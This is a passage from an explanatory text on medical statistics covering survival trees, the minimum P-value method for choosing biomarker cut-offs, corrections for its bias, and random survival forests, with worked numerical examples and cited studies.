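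A patient's score is 1 if they died or 0 if they were still alive, minus the hazard accumulated by the end of their follow-up. A high score means an early death. In the example, the accumulated hazard increases by 1/6 at the first death, 1/5 at the second, 1/4 at the third and 1/3 at the fourth. Patient 6, the first to die, therefore scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, and patient 4, the second to die, scores 1 − (1/6 + 1/5), or 0.63. Patient 1, who was still alive after all four deaths, scores −0.95.

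The program multiplies each patient's score by their marker value and adds up the results, which gives 5.75. If the six marker values were assigned to the patients at random, a total at least this far from zero would occur in 7.8% of the possible arrangements, so p = 0.078. At the usual 5% level, the program would leave the six patients in one group. The ordinary search would have split them with a chi-square of 5.05, which corresponds to p = 0.025 if the other four cut-offs are ignored.

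Because the test also decides when to stop, the tree needs no pruning. With several predictors, the program usually corrects the p-values for their number. Liu, Zhou and colleagues note in *A comparative study of forest methods for time-to-event data* that the two steps reduce the bias but take much longer to compute. Like any stopping rule, the method will miss two markers that matter only in combination. The simple test is designed to detect a steady trend, so it can also miss a marker that is dangerous at both extremes, as body weight often is.

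Choosing the predictor first does not always remove the bias completely. GUIDE, another program that does this, groups continuous measurements into four categories for its test. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, it chose the predictors about equally often when none mattered, but favoured the yes/no predictor when all five mattered equally. Their method finds the best cut-off for each predictor on one resampled part of the data and compares the predictors on another, partly overlapping part. It chose the predictors about equally often in both situations.

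### Comparing the splitting rules

The log-rank test is one of many ways to score a split. Some rules measure how different the two new groups are, and others measure how similar the patients are within each group. Radespiel-Tröger, Rabenstein and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of tree-based methods for prognostic stratification of survival data*, tested seven tree-growing methods on patients with gallbladder stones and on simulated data. Each simulated sample had 250 patients drawn from a true tree with five leaves, with varying censoring and hazards.

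They judged the trees by the integrated Brier score. At each point in time, the score takes the squared difference between a patient's predicted chance of being alive and what happened (1 for alive, 0 for dead). It then averages these over patients and times, with an adjustment for censoring. A lower score is better. Four methods scored best. Three used the log-rank test, and the fourth used a likelihood based on a constant hazard within each leaf. One of the three corrected its p-values for the number of possible cut-offs and did no pruning. The authors thought the choice among the four could depend on how simple a tree the doctors wanted and on medical considerations.

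The evidence is limited because it comes from one disease and one simulated tree. *Random forests for survival data* (2024) summarises a later simulation of nine older rules, in which all but two performed about equally well. A researcher who uses the log-rank test, with some correction for the number of cut-offs, is unlikely to lose much accuracy.

### Small changes in the data, different trees

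In the example with six patients, leaving out one patient produced a different tree. Trees grown from larger datasets have the same weakness. Each split decides which patients the program searches next, so a small change near the top can alter every split below it.

Dannegger (1997), in *Tree stability diagnostics and some remedies against instability*, examined a tree grown on 315 breast cancer patients in Munich, 102 of whom had relapsed. The tree first split patients by whether the cancer had spread to more than six lymph nodes. When Dannegger plotted the log-rank score for every possible cut-off, this one stood out clearly. The tree then split the patients with six or fewer affected nodes by their level of PAI, a protein in the tumour tissue, with a cut-off of about 27.5. Here the plot had two separate peaks. Dannegger repeated the search in many bootstrap samples, which are random samples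 of these patients drawn with replacement, and the interval of likely cut-offs covered both peaks. The chosen cut-off also put only 23 of the 255 patients on one side.

The tree went on to split on PAI three more times, and in one branch the results are hard to believe.

| PAI level | Patients | Relapses |
|---|---|---|
| Below 8.24 | 79 | 4 |
| 8.24 to 10.42 | 20 | 9 |
| 10.42 to 14.8 | 16 | 0 |

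No known property of the protein would explain why a woman's risk should jump to nearly one in two and then fall to zero as the level rises a little further. All of these splits had p-values below 0.05. A regression model with a smooth curve for PAI would probably have described the relationship better, and Dannegger himself thought a series of cut-offs described it badly.

The growing method can change the tree as much as the data can. Zhou and colleagues built two trees from the same 991 people with mild cognitive impairment and the same 19 measurements. The tree from the standard program split first on a test of memory and thinking, at a cut-off of 15.84. The tree from their own method split first on a questionnaire about everyday activities, used the memory test further down with a cut-off of 18.94, and included a gene that the other tree left out. Both trees ended with three groups whose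 survival curves were clearly separated. Either tree would have looked convincing in a journal, and a reader who saw only one might have concluded that its first measurement was the most important one for the disease.

Unstable trees also tend to predict worse. In a 2006 follow-up to the comparison of splitting rules, *Association between Split Selection Instability and Predictive Error in Survival Trees*, the researchers used six methods to regrow trees on bootstrap samples of the gallstone patients. The methods that kept changing their first predictor tended to have larger errors, and the corrected log-rank test without pruning had the smallest errors. The researchers recommend showing doctors the results of this kind of check. It takes little work to grow the tree again on a few hundred bootstrap samples and report how often the same predictor comes first and how widely its cut-off varies.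 Averaging the trees from all the samples gives steadier predictions but doesn't produce a single tree that a doctor can follow.

### Searching for the best whole tree

*The use of classification and regression trees* (2001), a critique written for clinical epidemiologists, attributed the faults of trees to their hierarchical structure, which can hide simple rules and often produces subgroups that are hard to interpret or believe. Its author doubted that refining the method would help. Computer scientists have since tried to remove at least the greedy part by scoring complete trees instead of single splits. This is difficult because the number of possible trees grows extremely fast with the number of questions, and finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

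*Optimal Survival Trees* (Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) describes a local search that starts with a complete tree, changes one split at a time, and keeps each change that improves the tree as a whole. The search may not find the optimal tree, because it can get stuck on one that no single change would improve even though a better tree exists. The program therefore repeats the search from many different starting trees.

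*Optimal Survival Trees: A Dynamic Programming Approach* (Huisman, van der Linden and Demirović, 2024) introduced the first method guaranteed to find the best survival tree within a size limit. If a tree may have at most three questions on any path, the best tree for each possible first question joins the best left and right subtrees with at most two questions on any path, and the program can find those subtrees independently. It repeats this down to single leaves, stores each result in case the same group of patients comes up again, and drops any option that can't beat the best tree found so far.

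This works only if the scores of the leaves add up, and log-rank chi-squares don't add up in any useful way. Huisman and colleagues use a likelihood instead. Apart from a constant, the gain from a split is the sum over the two groups of O × ln(O/E), where O is the observed number of deaths and E the expected number. For the six patients, the cut-off between 3 and 4 gives 1 × ln(1/2.85) + 3 × ln(3/1.15), or 1.83. Isolating patient 6 gives only 1.06. The two splits were almost tied under the log-rank test, so the scoring rule can matter a great deal when a group is very small.

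*Optimal Sparse Survival Trees* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that minimises the integrated Brier score plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. With a penalty of 0.01, an extra leaf must reduce the Brier score by more than 0.01 to be included. This resembles the penalty in split-complexity pruning, but the program applies it to all possible trees, not just to the branches of one it has already grown. It usually finished within seconds. On 17 datasets, 11 of them real survival data, its trees fitted better than greedy trees while using fewer leaves, and they generally predicted better in cross-validation too.

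The gains from optimal trees are much smaller on new patients than on development data. On simulated development data, Huisman and colleagues' optimal tree fitted up to 34% better than a conditional inference tree. They then tested both methods on 15 real datasets, not all of them medical, with more than 2,000 records each. Their method did better often enough for the difference to be statistically significant, but the average C-index was practically the same on the 14 datasets that both could handle. *Evolving Features vs Evolving Entire Trees with GP for Interpretable Survival Analysis* (Schlender, Bosman and Alderliesten, 2026) compared the same optimal method with an ordinary log-rank tree on breast cancer patients kept out of the development data.

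| C-index on new data, at most three questions per path | Split by split | Whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| Huisman and colleagues, average of 14 datasets | 0.671 | 0.672 |
| Schlender and colleagues, 696 German patients | 0.643 | 0.639 |
| Schlender and colleagues, 381 patients from the METABRIC study | 0.606 | 0.620 |

A forest scored 0.668 and 0.630 on the two groups of breast cancer patients, so there was still room for improvement. Schlender and colleagues gained more by combining the original measurements into new ones before growing the tree. Even a greedy tree then scored 0.684 and 0.657, although they reported the best of many candidate models, which inflates the scores.

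Whole-tree search does fix the failure with pairs of markers. Schlender and colleagues simulated 5,000 patients whose survival depended on two yes/no questions in combination, neither of which gave the best first split. The true tree had an integrated Brier score of 0.074 (lower is better), while a greedy tree given the two original measurements scored 0.106. With the two correct questions added to its options, the greedy tree still often started with a misleading split and scored 0.083. It found the true tree only when those two questions were its only options. The methods that optimised the whole tree always found it, once another program had built suitable yes/no questions for them. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (2026) cites evidence that greedy trees are larger than optimal ones on average, and less accurate on new data when both have the same depth.

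But the best tree for the development data isn't necessarily the best for the next patient. A program that examines every tree has more opportunities to fit chance patterns than one that examines a single path, and it depends just as much on the penalty, the limit on depth and the number of patients. Huisman and colleagues gave their program only about ten cut-offs for each measurement, spread evenly through the patients, which makes the search possible and probably avoids some of the worst cut-offs. Even with an optimised tree, patients just above and just below a cut-off can get very different forecasts. *Soft decision trees for survival analysis* (Consolo, Amaldi and Carrizosa, 2025) addresses that by optimising a whole tree with gradual splits.

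Optimal trees are not unique in practice either, because many other trees can score almost as well. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) describes a program that produces an approximate list of these near-optimal trees for yes/no outcomes. On a dataset of 5,000 customers, it found more than a million trees that were better than the best tree from a rival method. A program that returns only the best tree hides the others, one of which could come first in a slightly different sample. If a hospital had such a list for its own patients, its doctors could pick a tree that uses tests they already order and cut-offs they recognise, with almost no loss of accuracy on the development data.

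## What goes wrong when the data choose the cut-off

Researchers often search a single measurement for the best cut-off, as a tree does when it chooses a split. To divide patients into "high" and "low" groups on a new blood test or tumour marker, they keep whichever cut-off best separates the survival curves. Because this search involves one measurement rather than many, statisticians have been able to work out how misleading it is, and most of their results also apply to trees.

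### The minimum P-value method

Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, described the usual procedure. Researchers divide the patients at each value of the marker in turn and compare the two groups with a log-rank test. They call the cut-off with the lowest P-value "optimal", draw Kaplan–Meier curves for the two groups it creates and report that P-value. In most cases they then put the new high/low variable into a Cox model with other characteristics. Altman objected to the word "optimal" and called the procedure the minimum P-value method.

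A P-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention a result below 0.05 counts as significant, so a marker unrelated to survival should pass about 5% of the time if the researchers fix one cut-off before they look at the outcomes. If they try many cut-offs and report the best, about 40% of such markers pass. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned of this in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*.

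Polley and Dignam (2021), in *Statistical Considerations in the Evaluation of Continuous Biomarkers*, simulated patients whose survival had no connection with their marker. With 300 patients, searching 50 cut-offs gave a significant result in 37.3% of the datasets, and searching 300 gave one in 43.3%. The rate hardly changed with the number of patients, so a larger study gives no protection against these false positives.

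Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher got a similar result from real records in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*. They used data on 109 women in Freiburg with breast cancer, including each woman's S-phase fraction, the percentage of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. They shuffled these percentages among the women at random, which destroys any link with the outcome, and then searched for the best cut-off. They did this 100 times, and the best cut-off had a P-value below 0.05 in 44 of the shuffled datasets.

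Moving the cut-off to the next value moves only one patient from one group to the other, so neighbouring tests give nearly the same result. A worthless marker is therefore less likely to pass than it would be if all the tests were independent. Searching for the best cut-off of one marker is about as risky as testing ten unrelated markers and reporting the best, which would give a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of at least one false positive.

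### Correcting the P-value

The log-rank test assumes a single comparison, whereas the search reports the largest of many test results. Statisticians have worked out how large that maximum tends to be when the marker is worthless, and they call it a maximally selected rank statistic. Holländer and colleagues give the resulting correction as

P = φ(z)(z − 1/z) × ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(z)/z

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve that corresponds to the minimum P-value, φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point, and ε is the share of patients at each end of the range whose values the researchers did not try as cut-offs. When ε is 10%, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

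P ≈ −1.63 × Pmin × (1 + 2.35 × ln Pmin)

Altman applied the correction to a 1997 breast cancer study of two markers, Ki-67 (a protein found in dividing cells) and the S-phase fraction. The study reported P-values of 0.0224 for Ki-67 and 0.0028 for the S-phase fraction. The corrected value for Ki-67 is −1.63 × 0.0224 × (1 + 2.35 ln 0.0224) = 0.29, and the same formula gives 0.06 for the S-phase fraction. Both match the corrected values Altman gave, and neither is significant.

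| Minimum P-value | Short formula | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.0224 | 0.289 | 0.290 |
| 0.007 | 0.122 | 0.123 |
| 0.0028 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| 0.002 | 0.044 | 0.045 |

According to the first row, a marker with no prognostic value would reach 0.05 about half the time. That is somewhat above the simulated rates because the formula is an approximation for very large samples with very many possible cut-offs. The last row is close to Altman's rule that a minimum P-value of 0.002 is equivalent to about an ordinary 0.05. In a log-rank test, the best cut-off needs a chi-square of about 9.3 to be significant, compared with 3.84 for a cut-off fixed in advance.

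The constants depend on how much of the range the researchers searched. Debian's *function.MinPvalue.R*, part of a free statistics package for choosing cut-offs, contains the same two constants for a search that leaves out 10% at each end, and −3.13 and 1.65 for one that leaves out 5%. With the second pair, the S-phase P-value of 0.0028 becomes 0.076 instead of 0.058, because a wider search has more chances to produce a small P-value. Readers can quickly apply either pair to a published P-value if the paper reports the search. Altman noted that many papers do not explain how the researchers chose the cut-off.

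### Exaggerated hazard ratios

Choosing the cut-off with the smallest P-value distorts the hazard ratio as well as the P-value. Of all the cut-offs tried, this one tends to have the most extreme hazard ratio, partly because of chance. Lausen and Schumacher (1996) found in *Evaluating the effect of optimized cutoff values* that choosing the cut-off this way overestimates the difference between the groups.

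In the Freiburg data, before any shuffling, the best cut-off for the S-phase fraction was 10.7%. Women above it had 2.37 times the hazard of relapse, another cancer or death, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.27 to 4.43. The P-value of 0.007 becomes 0.123 after correction. To correct the hazard ratio, Holländer and colleagues multiplied its logarithm, β, by a shrinkage factor:

c = (β² − v) / β²

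where v is the estimated variance of β. The logarithm of 2.37 is 0.864 and v is about 0.10, so c is about 0.86. The shrunken logarithm is 0.743, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of 2.10.

Even so, the confidence interval around it is too narrow, because the usual calculation treats the cut-off as known in advance. Holländer and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples from the 109 women and repeated the whole procedure in each, including the search for a cut-off. The variation among the results gave an interval from 0.74 to 5.97. A hazard ratio of 1, meaning no effect, lies well inside this interval, which agrees with the corrected P-value.

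They also simulated studies of 100 patients and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true value. With a worthless marker, the ordinary interval contained it only 59.5% of the time, compared with 76.9% after shrinkage alone and 95.2% for the bootstrap interval. When the true hazard ratio was about 1.65 or more, the ordinary interval contained it close to 95% of the time. The exaggeration is therefore worst for weak markers, which researchers are most likely to be unsure about.

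Putting the chosen cut-off into a Cox model does not remove the bias, because the high/low variable was already fitted to these patients' outcomes. In the 1997 study that Altman criticised, the S-phase fraction was the only significant factor in the model and was judged the strongest. Holländer and colleagues discuss a similar study of VEGF, a protein that promotes the growth of blood vessels. After adjustment for the standard risk factors, women with breast cancer and a VEGF level above the best cut-off had a hazard ratio for death of 1.82 (P = 0.017). Shrinkage reduces the ratio to about 1.64, and the short formula turns the P-value into 0.24. Some evidence remains in the unadjusted analysis, where the formula turns a P-value of 0.0004 into 0.011.

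### Why studies disagree about the cut-off

Polley and Dignam cite a review that found "optimal" cut-offs for the S-phase fraction ranging from 2.6% to 15%, and Holländer and colleagues report 19 different ones in the literature. For Ki-67, a review of 85 studies found cut-offs from 0% to 28.6%. Altman describes the same problem with cathepsin D, an enzyme that researchers measured in breast tumours. A meta-analysis of 11 studies found cut-offs from 24 to 78 pmol/mg and widely differing estimates of effect. Altman thought the minimum P-value method probably accounted for some of the disagreement. By 2001 an American expert panel on tumour markers recommended neither cathepsin D nor the S-phase fraction for prognosis in breast cancer.

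Chance is one reason for the scatter, and the mix of patients in each study is another. Giannoni, Baruah and colleagues (2014), in *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, examined 33 studies of peak oxygen uptake, a measure of fitness that helps doctors decide which patients with heart failure need a transplant. Eighteen had found a significant cut-off, ranging from 10 to 18 ml/kg/min. These cut-offs closely followed the average uptake of each study's patients, with a correlation of 0.86. The other 15 studies had found no significant cut-off, and the values they tested were about three times as far from their patients' average.

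To see why, the researchers simulated 1,500 patients whose yearly risk of death rose steadily from almost 0 to 15%, with no step. The search always found a "most significant" cut-off. In subgroups of 500 patients with lower or higher risks, the best cut-off fell near each subgroup's average. The log-rank test works best when both groups are large, which favours a cut-off near the middle. If risk rises smoothly, a hospital with sicker patients will therefore find a different cut-off from a hospital with healthier ones, even though the disease behaves the same way in both.

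This does not contradict the finding of Zhou and colleagues that chosen cut-offs cluster near the ends of the range, because they saw that clustering when the marker had almost no effect, whereas Giannoni and colleagues simulated a strong marker. In both cases the position of the cut-off depends more on the arithmetic of the statistical test than on any property of the disease.

### A glioblastoma gene in three groups of patients

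*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* (Donnini, Bellan and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without a search for a cut-off in the same patients. Laboratory work had suggested that the gene *TMEM164* helps glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, resist radiotherapy. The supporting evidence from patients was a pair of survival curves from one database, divided at an unspecified cut-off. The 2026 study tested the gene's activity in three separate groups of patients, one North American and two Chinese. It first estimated the hazard ratio for each standard deviation of activity, without dividing the patients, and then searched for the best cut-off.

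| Patients | Hazard ratio per standard deviation | Hazard ratio at the best cut-off | P-value | Corrected P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153, North American | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.083 | 0.70 |
| 104, Chinese | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.004 | 0.094 |
| 73, Chinese | 1.26 | 1.79 | 0.030 | 0.50 |

A team with only the second group could have reported that high activity nearly doubles the hazard of death, with P = 0.004. In the North American patients the best cut-off pointed the opposite way, so that high activity appeared to protect them. The cut-offs also fell at different places: at the 25th percentile in the first group, near the median in the second and at the 67th percentile in the third. None of the three results survived correction. (The short formula gives 0.08 for the second group. The researchers used a related approximation, and such methods differ somewhat in small samples.)

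Without a cut-off, none of the three groups showed a significant association, and the combined hazard ratio was 1.11 per standard deviation, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.61. Donnini and colleagues also fitted smooth curves and found no sign of a step in any group. The gene may still have a modest effect, since the interval allows for one, and the study did not test its protein, but the data do not support a hazard ratio of 1.83.

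### How far the best cut-off moves with sample size

The clearest measurements of this instability come from questionnaires that screen for depression. These are diagnostic tools, so the calculation doesn't have to account for survival times or censoring. Researchers usually choose the cut-off with the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Sensitivity is the share of people with depression who screen positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who screen negative.

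Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The studies included 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression. The researchers treated these people as the whole population, in which the best cut-off was a score of 8 or more, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes and selected the best cut-off in each sample.

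In samples of 100 people, the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21 and was 8 in only 17% of the samples. In samples of 1,000, it ranged from 5 to 11 and was 8 in a third of them. All the samples came from the same people, so differences between populations cannot explain the spread. The questionnaire also looked better in the samples than it was.

| People per sample | Sensitivity overstated, cut-off chosen in the sample | Sensitivity overstated, cut-off fixed at 8 |
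|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | −0.8 |
| 200 | 4.9 points | 0.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points | −0.1 |

Specificity stayed within one point of its true value throughout. Only about one person in ten had depression, so a sample of 100 contained around ten cases, and a search can improve the apparent sensitivity by moving the cut-off past one or two of them. The real studies in the pool had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases, and their own best cut-offs ran from 3 to 18. (Levis and colleagues did not propose 8 for clinics. It came from mixing studies with different ways of diagnosing depression, and the usual cut-off of 10 has better support.)

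Bhandari, Levis and colleagues had found much the same for the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale in an earlier study, *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates of depression screening tools*. They resampled the records of 13,255 people in the same way. The best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 in samples of 100 and from 8 to 13 in samples of 1,000. Estimates of sensitivity were too high by 7 points in the smaller samples and by 1 point in the larger ones.

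Prognostic studies use the Youden index too. *Prognostic nutritional index and inflammatory indices as predictors of perioperative infection*, a commentary on a study of patients with Cushing syndrome, a hormonal disease, points out that cut-offs such as 51.4 for a nutrition score and 1,141 for an inflammation index came from the same patients whose infections the study then analysed. The commentary accepts that the associations are plausible but treats the exact cut-offs and the large odds ratios as preliminary. The problem is worse with survival data, because censoring reduces the number of known outcomes.

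### Comparing ways to choose a cut-off

Porthun and Wienke (2025), in *Comparison of multivariable methods for determining cutpoints of biomarkers*, compared the minimum P-value method with eight methods that take other patient characteristics into account. They simulated patients whose hazard tripled at a known cut-off, using 500 datasets in each of 162 scenarios. The scenarios differed in the number of patients, the censoring, the shape of the survival curve and the position of the cut-off.

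Most methods placed the cut-off too close to the median, and the error grew when the true cut-off was further from it. The table gives the average error, in standard deviations, when the true cut-off was 1.2 standard deviations above the median.

| Method | All scenarios | 250 patients, 80% censored |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting Cox model with other characteristics | −0.02 | −0.09 |
| Minimum P-value, log-rank test | −0.05 | −0.18 |
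| Best-fitting Cox model, half the patients | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| Highest C-index | −0.15 | −0.43 |

The last column comes from one of the three shapes of survival curve. If the measurement follows a bell curve, 11.5% of patients are above the true cut-off, while about 22% are above the one chosen using the C-index in the small, heavily censored samples. Porthun and Wienke also tried a version of the Cox model that gives the two groups separate baseline hazards. Its cut-off was off by more than one standard deviation, enough to put over 30% of patients in the wrong group.

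The most accurate method tries each cut-off in a Cox model that already contains the other characteristics and keeps the one that fits best. It did better because the other characteristics explain part of the variation in survival that would otherwise obscure the cut-off. But the simulation included a real step with a large hazard ratio, which made the task easier for every method. It measured how well the methods locate such a step and did not test what they do when there is no step.

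The methods gave different cut-offs on real data. For 500 patients admitted with heart attacks, choosing the cut-off that gave the best-fitting Cox model produced 83 beats per minute for heart rate, but the same method applied to half the patients produced 100. A cut-off of 83 places 265 patients in the high group, while a cut-off of 100 places 125 there. Methods based on a measure similar to the C-index gave 76. Porthun and Wienke advise researchers to divide a measurement in two only if they cannot avoid it.

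### What can be said for cut-offs

Williams, Mandrekar and colleagues (2006) argue for cut-offs on practical grounds in *Finding Optimal Cutpoints for Continuous Covariates with Binary and Time-to-Event Outcomes*, a Mayo Clinic technical report. Doctors need categories to decide who gets a treatment and who may enter a trial, and a hazard ratio for "high" against "low" is easy to explain. A cut-off also avoids assuming that risk rises in a straight line. They argue that even when risk does not jump at a particular value, two groups are a reasonable summary as long as risk only rises or only falls as the measurement increases.

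Doctors need categories to make decisions, but they can compare a predicted risk with a risk threshold without dividing each measurement that went into the prediction. Dividing a measurement also discards information. Polley and Dignam studied the neutrophil–lymphocyte ratio, a sign of inflammation, in 605 women with triple-negative breast cancer. They found a highly significant curved relationship between the ratio and survival (P < 0.0001), but when they divided the women at the median, the difference in survival was not significant (hazard ratio 1.16, P = 0.27).

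Risk may also change abruptly at a certain level of a measurement. Mizuno, Kitada and colleagues (2009), in *PrognoScan*, cite laboratory studies in which a gene contributes to cancer only above a certain level of activity. Such a step in cells may not appear among patients, because tumours contain many kinds of cell and each patient may cross the critical level at a different reading, which smooths the step out. Researchers should therefore check for a step rather than assume one. Williams and colleagues recommend plotting a smooth curve of risk against the measurement. A cut-off is justified if the curve is nearly flat, then rises or falls steeply, then is nearly flat again.

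Their own example shows that a plausible curve can mislead. They asked whether patients who stopped taking a type of blood pressure drug longer before surgery were less likely to have dangerously low blood pressure under anaesthetic. The curve fell between about 5 and 15 hours, which looked enough like a step to justify searching for a cut-off. The best cut-off was 9 hours, with a P-value of 0.020. After correction the P-value was 0.339, and none of the other cut-offs did better.

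The strongest reply to the critics is that researchers no longer have to report uncorrected P-values. PrognoScan, a public website built by Mizuno and colleagues, searches for the best cut-off for any gene in more than 40 sets of cancer patients and corrects the P-value automatically. For the gene for Ki-67, a marker of cell division, 52 of 152 tests (34%) were still significant after correction, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

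Correction solves only part of the problem. PrognoScan corrects for the number of cut-offs tried within a test, but the user may run dozens of tests. Mizuno and colleagues reported a new link between breast cancer and a gene called *SIX1* based on 5 significant results out of 28. Chance would produce one or two, and four of the five came from groups that included patients from Uppsala, so the five are not independent. *GradientScanSurv*, a paper about a rival tool, objects that a single corrected P-value hides how the association changes along the scale. *Innovations in biomarker stratification for precision oncology*, a review of methods for dividing cancer patients into groups, adds that corrections do not make the cut-off stable. It cites a genetic signature for lymphoma that looked strong in the patients whose data were used to choose the cut-off but failed in others.

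Correction also makes it harder to detect real effects. In simulations by Holländer and colleagues with 100 patients and a true hazard ratio of about 1.65, the corrected test was significant in only 45% of datasets. A researcher who fixed a single cut-off in advance, close to the true one, would usually have a better chance of detecting the effect.

Sometimes two teams arrive at nearly the same cut-off. Polley and Dignam describe two lymphoma studies that used scans to measure how much sugar the tumours took up early in treatment. The falls in uptake that best separated patients who did well from those who did not were 65.7% and 66%. These cut-offs agree much more closely than those found for cathepsin D. But each team tested its cut-off on the same patients it had used to choose it, so the agreement supports the cut-off but is little evidence of how well it predicts.

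### Keeping the measurement whole

The simplest alternative is to put the measurement into a Cox model as a number. Polley and Dignam illustrate this with the Nottingham Prognostic Index for breast cancer:

0.17 × tumour size in centimetres + 0.76 × lymph node stage + 0.81 × tumour grade

Two women whose tumours measure 1.9 cm and 2.1 cm differ by 0.034 points on the score, whereas one step in grade adds 0.81. A cut-off at 2 cm would put the two women in different groups. Researchers can still divide the score into risk groups, and these boundaries matter less because the score has already used all the information. For a 21-gene score that predicts the return of breast cancer, researchers set the boundaries at 18 and 31 using one trial and then tested them on another.

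A straight line is the wrong shape if risk is high at both ends of a measurement's range. Researchers usually use a regression spline instead, which joins several short curves smoothly. Another option is a fractional polynomial, which combines simple powers of the measurement, such as its square root and its square. The data determine the shape of either curve, and a real step in risk would appear as a steep section. Researchers who then want a cut-off can see whether the curve has a natural place for one.

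Smooth curves can overfit too. The curve that Williams and colleagues drew for the blood pressure drugs had bumps at 5 and 25 hours that they could not explain medically and attributed to chance. The remedy is to decide beforehand how flexible the curve may be. In the sample size example with R² = 0.10, a spline that uses three parameters instead of one would need about 170 more patients. This number is known, unlike the number of extra patients needed to allow for a cut-off search.

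Some teams need a cut-off anyway, perhaps because nurses will apply the rule at the bedside. They can fix it before looking at the outcomes, using earlier studies or a value that laboratories already treat as abnormal. *Associations Between Serum Bone Biomarkers in Early Breast Cancer* describes how researchers in the AZURE trial did this with P1NP, a protein fragment that bones release as they form. They set the cut-off for predicting spread to the bones at 70. They then checked other values and found the strongest result at about 64, which they judged close enough. Because they kept 70, their P-value needs no correction for the search.

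Splitting patients at the median keeps the false-positive rate at 5%, because researchers can find the median without looking at the outcomes. But the median still comes from the data and differs between hospitals, so the same reading could be "high" in one and "low" in another. Splitting there can also hide a real effect, as happened with the neutrophil–lymphocyte ratio.

### The same search at every split of a tree

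Holländer and colleagues note that choosing a cut-off from the data is the basic building block of classification and regression trees. A tree makes the problem worse because it searches many predictors at once and repeats the search inside every new group.

If a study has ten predictors that are unrelated to each other and to survival, and each has a 40% chance of yielding a cut-off with a P-value below 0.05, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or more than 99%. A tree that uses this uncorrected test as its stopping rule will almost always split patients who should have stayed in one group. To keep the chance of a false split at 5%, the best split would need a chi-square of about 14. The usual pruning penalty of 2 to 4 per split is far below that, so pruning on the same patients will not reliably remove chance splits. After such a search, the P-values below 0.05 for the PAI splits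 in Dannegger's breast cancer tree are weak evidence. Cut-offs from the small groups further down a tree are even less stable, judging by the depression samples of 100.

Conditional inference trees test each predictor before looking for a cut-off, so they seldom split on one with no prognostic value. But they still choose the cut-off that best separates the patients, which exaggerates the hazard ratio between the two groups even when the P-value is valid.

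Researchers can reduce the damage by giving the program a short list of cut-offs for each measurement, but the list has to be very short. In the simulations by Polley and Dignam, going from 300 cut-offs to 50 lowered the false-positive rate only from 43% to 37%. With three cut-offs, the rate can't exceed 15% for each measurement, and doctors are more likely to trust the result if earlier studies have tested those three.

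The shuffling experiment also works on a whole tree. Researchers can shuffle the survival records among the patients, keep each patient's measurements unchanged, and grow a tree with the same settings. If they do this 100 times, a sound procedure should leave all the patients in one group about 95 times. If the procedure produces a tree with several leaves in most of the runs, the tree from their real data probably contains chance splits too.

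## Random survival forests and boosted trees

Combining many trees can make predictions steadier. In a random survival forest, a program grows hundreds of trees independently and averages their predictions. In boosting, it adds small trees one after another, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Both methods still choose cut-offs from the data, but no single cut-off has much influence on the prediction.

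### Growing a random survival forest

*Random survival forests* (Ishwaran, Kogalur and colleagues, 2008) extended Leo Breiman's 2001 random forest method to censored data. For each tree, the program first draws a bootstrap sample as large as the study. Some patients appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear. These missing patients are called out-of-bag for that tree. (The chance of missing a given patient in n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.37 unless n is very small.)

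The program then grows a survival tree on the sample. At each split it draws a few predictors at random, often about the square root of the total (four out of 16, for example), and searches only those for the cut-off with the highest log-rank score. Without this restriction, a strong predictor such as cancer stage would be used for the first split in nearly every tree, and the trees would be much alike. The program does not prune the tree, and it keeps splitting until any further split would leave a leaf with fewer deaths than the minimum the researcher has set.

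Each leaf predicts a cumulative hazard, which adds up the deaths at each time divided by the patients then under observation:

H(t) = Σ d/Y

In the earlier example with six patients, the three with high marker values died at 6, 10 and 14 months. Their cumulative hazard at one year is 1/3 + 1/2, or 0.83, and the matching chance of surviving the year is exp(−0.83), or 43%. (The Kaplan–Meier curve gives 33%. The two estimates are close except in very small groups.)

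For a new patient, the program follows the questions in every tree to a leaf and averages the cumulative hazards of those leaves. To rank patients by a single number, Ishwaran and colleagues add up each patient's averaged cumulative hazard at the follow-up times of everyone in the study. The total estimates how many people in the study would have died if all had been like this patient.

### How averaging turns a step into a slope

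Suppose a forest has only three trees, and each asks one question about a blood enzyme. They grew on different bootstrap samples, so their cut-offs are 310, 365 and 420. Each tree predicts a 10% risk of death within a year below its cut-off and 40% above it. (Averaging risks instead of hazards keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| Enzyme reading | Cut-off 310 | Cut-off 365 | Cut-off 420 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
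| Below 310 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 310 to 365 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 365 to 420 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 30% |
| Above 420 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

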